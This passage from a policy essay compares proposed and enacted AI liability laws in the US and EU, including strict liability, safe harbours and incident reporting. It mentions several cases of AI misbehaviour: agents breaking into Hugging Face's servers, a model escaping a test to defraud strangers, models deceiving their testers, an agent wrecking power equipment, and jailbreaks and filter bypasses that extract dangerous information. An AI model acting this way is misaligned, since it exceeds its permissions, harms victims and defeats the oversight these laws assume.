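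For harm below these thresholds, a companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model and give courts factors for deciding whether the model was defective. Deployers and distributors could share liability according to how much each contributed to the harm.

### One blackout under five bills

Suppose a developer tests its model for hacking ability, monitors its customers and blocks dangerous requests. Criminals, who are never found, evade these safeguards by dividing an attack into steps that look harmless. In January, the model runs as an agent and wrecks equipment at several power companies. Replacing the equipment costs $1.5 billion, and frozen pipes burst in thousands of homes, causing another $500 million of damage.

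| Bill | Must a careful developer pay? | Harm covered | Who can sue | Likely result of the blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No | Critical harm, such as a $500 million cyberattack | California's attorney general | Developer pays nothing |
| AI LEAD Act | Only for a broken promise or a defective model | Injury, property damage, financial loss, distress | Individuals and attorneys general | Developer might pay households part of their $500 million |
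| Hawley-Murphy bill | No | Hacking | Victims and attorneys general | Developer pays nothing |
| CLAIM Act | Yes | Harm caused by AI agents | People whom agents harm | Developer probably pays |
| ARCH Act | Yes | Catastrophic harm only | Victims and the state attorney general | Developer pays $2 billion, and perhaps penalties |

Under SB 1047 and the Hawley-Murphy bill, the developer's safeguards would protect it from liability, so the power companies, the households and their insurers would bear the losses. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would make no difference to the victims if the developer had published a plan and followed it.

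The AI LEAD Act has the least predictable result. A jury would have to decide whether a model that criminals could manipulate in this way was defective. If the jury found that it was, the developer would share liability with the criminals, because the bill also makes people liable for deliberately misusing an AI system. Each would owe only for the portion of the harm it had caused. If the jury assigned 30% of the harm to the developer, households would collect $150 million from it. The power companies might have to sue under state law.

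The CLAIM Act would probably make the developer pay if the final law held developers responsible for an agent that followed a criminal's instructions.

The attack causes more than $1 billion in damage and disrupts critical infrastructure, either of which is enough under the ARCH Act. The developer could still argue that the criminals caused the blackout. Courts sometimes decide that a deliberate crime breaks the link between an earlier act and the harm, and the bill has no clause about criminal misuse. The institute evidently wants the bill to cover such misuse, since its summary gives helping to develop a bioweapon as an example of catastrophic harm, and adding one sentence about misuse to the bill would settle the question.

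The largest frontier developers could probably afford a $2 billion award, but in a much larger disaster they would again be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages. The Future of Life Institute describes catastrophic AI harm as more than any "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb", which is a reason to prevent such harm rather than rely on compensation. Neither the ARCH Act nor the AI LEAD Act requires developers to carry insurance, and there are no reports of such a requirement in the other two federal and state proposals still under discussion.

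### Open models, small firms and other people's crimes

Strict liability is hardest on developers that publish their models for anyone to download. They can't monitor what users do or recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Under the ARCH Act, a developer would remain liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe involving the published model or another model built from it. If a small company removed the safeguards and a criminal used its version, the original developer, not the small company, would be strictly liable, though victims could still sue the small company for negligence.

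More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models. They argue that these models strengthen defences and make AI more transparent, 葉 reports. Anthropic's Dario Amodei doubts this. The security company Mindgard bypassed the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

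Advocates of strict liability can reply that a developer chooses whether to publish a model, knowing that it will lose control of it. If the expected damage is greater than what the developer would gain, it can keep the model on its own servers. This argument is persuasive when the danger is a pandemic. But a developer collects only a small part of the benefit from a model it gives away, so it might withhold one that would do far more good than harm.

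The ARCH Act covers any model that people can access from the state, and the AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. These rules would make it easier to sue foreign developers, but neither bill solves the problem of collecting damages from them.

The objection about small firms applies more strongly to the AI LEAD Act than to the ARCH Act. Under the AI LEAD Act, anyone who designs or substantially modifies an AI system can count as a developer, including a two-person start-up. The ARCH Act exempts start-ups, universities and ordinary deployers unless they have trained a frontier-scale model. It might still hurt small firms indirectly if their suppliers raised prices or stopped offering certain features. But it would also protect them by voiding contracts that made them cover a frontier developer's liability.

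Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to these exemptions. If training becomes more efficient, a company could build a dangerous model without ever using 10²⁶ calculations, and the bill wouldn't apply to it. Legislators could lower the threshold, but the bill would then cover the smaller companies they wanted to protect.

Many people would also find it unfair to make a careful company pay for a stranger's crime. A locksmith who teaches a class isn't liable for every burglary a student commits. Ramakrishnan's worry about discouraging useful models applies here too. Suppose a model prevents $5 billion in damage from cyberattacks each year, enables $2 billion in damage, and earns its developer $1 billion. Society gains $3 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the misuse would lose $1 billion and withdraw the model.

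The developer might instead restrict the riskiest features to customers whose identity it had checked. If that prevented three-quarters of the misuse and cost a fifth of the revenue, the developer would earn $800 million and expect to pay $500 million in damages, so it would keep the model available. Under negligence, it would have a reason to restrict those features only if it expected courts to require it. In earlier advice to senators, LawAI warned that existing law would do too little to deter malicious uses of AI. The criminals may be impossible to find or unable to pay, but the developer can take steps to prevent further attacks.

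The case for strict liability is therefore stronger for misuse that a developer can detect or restrict than for misuse of a model it no longer controls. The ARCH Act makes a small allowance for this by limiting liability for open models to foreseeable harm within five years. But another clause makes developers liable for "all catastrophic harm" their models cause, without those limits, and it isn't clear which clause would prevail.

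### Prospects in Congress

By early December 2026, there were no reports that either house of Congress had passed any of the federal bills. The AI LEAD Act, formally *S. 2937* (2025), went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described the Hawley-Murphy bill as already introduced, though Roll Call had called it "upcoming" earlier the same day. Trahan released the CLAIM Act as a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

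Other drafts combine liability with rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposal from March 2026 would impose a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws, which could prevent states from adopting the ARCH Act. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would let states provide stronger protection.

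Hawley and Trahan disagree with the administration's view that liability makes new rules unnecessary. Hawley has also proposed a federal programme to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte drafted the Great American AI Act, which would require large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that they have since introduced part of it as a separate bill.

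## Laws that tie liability to compliance with safety standards

A law can also make a company's liability depend on whether it followed a safety standard, which requires someone to write the standard first. In the European Union, proof that a product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement will make it easier for an injured person to win in court. Some American proposals would instead protect developers that complied with a standard.

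### The European Union's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. Manufacturers must pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. The directive covers software, including AI, whereas American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. It exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made one day earlier.

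A victim normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. But if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court presumes that it was defective. Suppose the law requires an AI system that controls a home boiler to switch it off at 90°C. The maker leaves out this feature and the boiler bursts. The homeowner only has to show that the feature was missing, without explaining how the AI works. The maker can still try to prove that the system was safe or that something else caused the burst.

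Following safety rules helps a manufacturer in a liability suit but doesn't guarantee that it will win, because a product can meet every rule and still be defective.

This presumption helps little where no rule exists, and no European rule specifies how often a chatbot may give dangerous medical advice. For complicated products, the directive also requires courts to presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding versions of this test, which may conflict with the directive.

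The fallback changes who has to prove what, but the court must still decide what counts as a defect. Where no specific rule applies, the court asks whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. For a chatbot that talks to suicidal teenagers, that question is nearly as hard to answer as what reasonable care requires.

Victims will also get more evidence. Once someone has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. According to Reed Smith, the manufacturer may have to organise the evidence so that the other side can understand it, not just hand over existing documents. In many member states, a company also can't keep its discussions with in-house lawyers secret.

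### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is harder than proving reasonable care, because it isn't enough that the company's own engineers missed the problem.

For frontier AI, however, this defence might be strongest in the most dangerous cases. If a model behaved well in every known test and then caused severe harm, its developer could argue that no test would have revealed the flaw. Victims could reply that AI companies had warned about such behaviour for years. A court would have to decide whether knowing that models in general might deceive their testers counts as being able to discover that a particular model would.

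The directive lets governments remove this defence. Finland plans to keep its existing rule, which makes manufacturers pay even for undiscoverable defects, while Germany plans to keep the defence for most products. A family whose house burned down because of an undiscoverable flaw in an AI system could therefore win compensation in Helsinki but lose the same case in Hamburg. Finland's rule is closer to the strict liability that Weil wants, but the Finnish market is probably too small to change how a frontier developer trains its models.

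### Losses the directive leaves out

Under the directive, people can claim compensation but companies can't. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, property used only for work, or data used for work. Each country will keep its own rules on compensation for pain and suffering.

Suppose a faulty AI agent deletes a family's photographs and a dentist's patient records. The family spends €2,000 recovering the photographs, and the dentist spends €200,000 rebuilding the records. The family can claim under the directive, but the dentist has to rely on her contract or on national negligence law. Hugging Face is a company, so it couldn't have used the directive after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers.

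A second law, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped some of the people and businesses that the first one leaves out. It was meant for victims who sue for negligence under national law. If a defendant had broken a legal duty meant to prevent the harm, the court could have presumed that this breach caused the AI system's harmful output. *Catastrophic Liability* quotes the proposal's definition of a duty of care as "a required standard of conduct, set by national or Union law". The directive would therefore also have worked best where legislators had already written a standard.

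The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business harmed by someone else's AI system must therefore usually prove carelessness and causation under national law, without the help the proposal would have given.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

EU governments have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing the directive. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. Another 12 countries had drafts, including Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands, which expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven had taken only early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

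Victims who sue a private company in a country that misses the deadline will generally have to rely on that country's old law, and may have to argue about whether software is a product. It will take years to find out whether the directive has made AI safer.

### Dean Ball's safe harbour

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private organisations certify frontier developers. Victims could not sue a certified developer under tort law for what its customers did with its models. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit behind a similar bill in California.

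Ball's main argument is that AI is a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. People defrauded by phone can't sue the phone company. Ball also imagines a world in which humans are only as intelligent as other apes until someone finds a spring whose water gives them human intelligence. If the seller of the water were liable for everything its drinkers did, nobody would stay in the business for long.

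The comparison is fair for harm that a developer can't practically prevent. But an AI model can help a caller write a convincing lie, which a phone company doesn't do, and an AI developer can monitor its models and refuse dangerous requests. Ball himself points out that many of the industries with this kind of protection are among the most heavily regulated in America.

Ball also objects that juries without technical expertise would set the first standards for AI, based on whichever accidents reached court first. In the 1980s, unpredictable liability left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day-care providers struggling to get insurance. Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business deployed Manus and someone got hurt, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, even if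 it was hardly to blame.

Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private certifiers. A developer could choose one, meet its safety and security standards, and undergo a yearly audit. The developer would lose its liability protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, was grossly negligent, or stopped meeting the standards. Developers that chose not to take part would remain subject to ordinary tort law.

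Suppose criminals use a certified model to steal $10 million from pensioners. The pensioners could sue the criminals if they could find them, but they could sue the developer over weak safeguards only if those safeguards were bad enough to count as gross negligence.

Under Ball's plan, developers would still have to obey consumer protection law, so suits like those the states have brought against OpenAI could continue. Developers would also remain liable for their own use of their models. Ball's example, given more than a year before the Hugging Face intrusion, was an OpenAI model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding strangers. The plan would therefore not have protected OpenAI from a negligence claim by Hugging Face.

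### Who would check the certifiers

Developers might favour the certifier that requires the least. Under Ball's proposal, however, the government can revoke the licence of a certifier that overlooks a serious problem at one company. Every company the certifier has certified then loses its protection from liability, so developers have a reason to avoid one with a bad reputation.

The threat of losing liability protection deters developers from choosing a lenient certifier only if the government is likely enough to revoke that certifier's licence. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $20 million a year in safety work, and losing protection would cost the developer $500 million. If the annual chance of revocation is 2%, the expected cost is $10 million a year and the developer will choose the lenient certifier. If the chance is 5%, the expected cost rises to $25 million and a stricter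 certifier is the better choice.

The government might hesitate to revoke a certifier's licence because there are few frontier developers. If three of the five leading companies used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits because of one company's failure. Ball admits that revocation is a blunt instrument, and wants the government to use it only for serious misconduct. But a certifier can be too lenient for years without doing anything that looks like serious misconduct.

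Ball suggests limiting how many of a certifier's staff come from AI companies and making staff sell their shares in those companies. These precautions are sensible, but they may rule out many of the people best able to judge a frontier model. He also hopes competition will lead certifiers to invent better methods, such as AI agents that constantly check whether a developer is following the rules. He takes this idea partly from a paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the certifiers would oversee.

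### If the certified practice proves inadequate

Suppose a certifier requires a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking. The developer installs it and passes the audit in January. In March, criminals discover a simple trick that gets past the filter, and in June they use the trick to steal $50 million. In an ordinary negligence case, a court could ask why the developer hadn't fixed the filter in those three months. Under Ball's plan, the victims would have to show that the delay was grossly negligent or reckless, or persuade the certifier that the developer had broken its rules.

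Courts would then lose the power Learned Hand used in *The T.J. Hooper*, when he held that a whole industry's practice could be negligent. Ball replies that certifiers would demand more than ordinary care, could withdraw a developer's protection, and would compete with rivals that might have better standards. But he doesn't specify whether withdrawing protection would let people sue over harm that had already happened. If it wouldn't, the people whose injuries revealed the problem would get no compensation.

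Ball complains that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85% under a federal programme for vaccine injuries. That programme has a fund to pay people who can't easily sue vaccine makers. Ball's plan has no such fund, so most victims of misuse would bear the loss themselves.

He is open to weaker protection. A certified developer might be fully protected only when the damage was below some limit, such as $500 million. Above that limit, courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise, or the developer could have no protection. This would preserve some liability for disasters but remove it for the smaller harms that developers can afford to pay for, which are the harms for which Shavell's model suggests liability works best.

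Schwartzstein and Shleifer's condition for a safe harbour also applies to Ball's plan. Protecting developers makes sense only if a certifier can tell safe models from unsafe ones reasonably well. The plan creates organisations that might learn to do this, but it would protect developers before anyone knew whether those organisations had succeeded.

### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 offered even stronger protection from liability than Ball proposed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, her family couldn't sue the company or the software's developer, because neither intended to hurt anyone.

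The committee also found that the bill placed few checks on the certifiers. They would have audited their own independence, and the attorney general could not have changed their plans. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, named itself as one of the few organisations qualified to become a certifier.

Lawyers for injured consumers and lobbyists for technology companies both opposed the bill. The lawyers said that courts could already take good standards into account and shouldn't have to honour bad ones. The lobbyists worried about vague terms and about having too little influence over the certifiers.

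| Version of SB 813 | What a successful audit or certificate would do in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Protect everyone involved, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which victims could rebut |
| January 2026 | Nothing specified |
| September 2026 (final) | Count as evidence but not decide the case |

The May version of SB 813 would probably have changed little, because someone suing for negligence already has to prove that the developer was careless, and the same evidence could have overcome the bill's presumption. The Senate's appropriations committee shelved the bill later that month. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators removed the presumption when they rewrote the bill, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) dates that revision to January 2026.

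Governor Newsom signed the final version of California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Audits are voluntary, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable. A company can pay its auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

This is close to how courts already treat industry standards, so the law's value depends on the quality of the audits. In June, legislators still wanted a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Under the final law, a state agency will instead choose qualified auditors and consider existing standards, and it has until January 2028 to set the criteria. California has removed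 the safe harbour and does not yet have the standard that was meant to justify it.

### A shield for the largest disasters

The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would have protected developers from liability without requiring outside certification. It applied to disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a person. A developer would not have been liable for such a disaster if it had published a safety plan and a report on its tests, followed the plan before releasing the model, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

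Each developer would have written its own plan, and nobody would have had to judge whether the plan was adequate. The plan would have had to describe whether and how the developer would use outside evaluators, so a developer could have complied by writing that it would not use any. A developer could also have skipped the plan and the report for a new model if it didn't expect the model to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

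The bill's protection depended on following the plan "prior to the release", so it might also have covered a company that neglected its plan afterward. Suppose a developer promised to monitor its model for attempts to make a biological weapon, but let the monitoring lapse after release. If it had done all the promised testing, victims would probably have had to prove that the lapse was reckless.

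The damage threshold would have given some developers a reason to argue that they had caused more damage than the victims claimed. A careless developer whose model did $900 million of damage could have faced an ordinary negligence claim, but if the damage reached $1 billion, it might have owed nothing. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act has similar thresholds but makes developers strictly liable above them.

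The nuclear industry had to provide billions of dollars for victims in return for its liability cap, whereas SB 3444 required no insurance or compensation fund. This weakens one possible defense of the bill, that a developer couldn't pay for the largest disasters anyway.

The bill stalled in May, when the Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois has since enacted a different law. Starting in 2028, it will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

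### Liability and the reporting of incidents

Writers of safety standards need to know what has gone wrong before, but companies with that information may fear that sharing it will get them sued. On 12 November 2026, officials from the White House's AI task force advised federal agencies to ease their policies on liability for cyber incidents so that AI companies would report them. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) attributes this account to an official who spoke anonymously because the meeting was private. The task force officials thought existing policies might discourage companies from sharing important information, and wanted agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months.

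A month earlier, the same task force had warned developers to report incidents or face consequences. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, was also working with the companies on shared safety standards, and incident reports would be useful for that work. But the new advice covers only action by federal agencies, so it doesn't stop victims or states from suing. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion four days after the meeting.

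Private lawsuits alone can give a developer a financial reason to hide harm. Suppose a developer discovers that its model helped criminals break into a hospital, which doesn't know that AI was involved. If the hospital finds out, it has a 40% chance of winning $100 million, so disclosure costs the developer an expected $40 million. A $1 million penalty for failing to report, the maximum under California's SB 53, can't outweigh that. The developer's lawyers might worry even about a confidential report to the state, because a plaintiff could later ask to see it.

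*Catastrophic Liability* takes the more optimistic view that good records reduce a company's liability. It cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that thoroughly documenting how a company manages risk can help it in court and make insurance easier to get. That is plausible for a record of precautions the company took, but a memo about a danger it found and didn't fix would increase its liability. The memo would also be more useful to someone writing a standard.

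If an agency waives penalties for companies that report incidents, it gives up some of its power to deter carelessness. Suppose it fines a company $100 million for an incident caused by carelessness and discovers 20% of the incidents that companies hide. Hiding one then costs an expected $20 million, so to make reporting cost less, the agency would have to lower the fine for reported incidents to less than $20 million. Or it could keep that fine at $100 million and charge more than $500 million for a hidden incident it discovers. Reporting would then cost less than hiding, and companies would still have a reason to prevent incidents. The agency would need legal authority for such a large fine, and the company would have to be able to pay it.

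Another option is to bar plaintiffs from using a company's report on an incident while still letting them sue the company, as Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods proposed for cyberattacks. A hospital suing over an AI incident, for example, could use the model's logs but not the developer's own analysis of its mistakes.

Under the European directive, a manufacturer that withholds evidence may lose its case. This discourages companies from hiding test results, but it may also discourage them from running tests whose results they would have to hand over.

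Ball's certifiers might get information more easily, because a developer that victims can't sue has less to fear from admitting a problem. They could also pass lessons between competitors that worry that talking directly would break antitrust law. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee feared that the original SB 813 would give businesses using certified models a reason to avoid learning about dangers, because they would lose their protection only for intentional misconduct.

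Ball's exception for recklessness gives developers a similar incentive not to look for flaws. A company that finds a flaw and releases the model anyway may be reckless and lose its protection, while a company that never looked may be only careless and would keep it. A certifier could require every developer to look, but only for dangers that somebody already knows how to test for.
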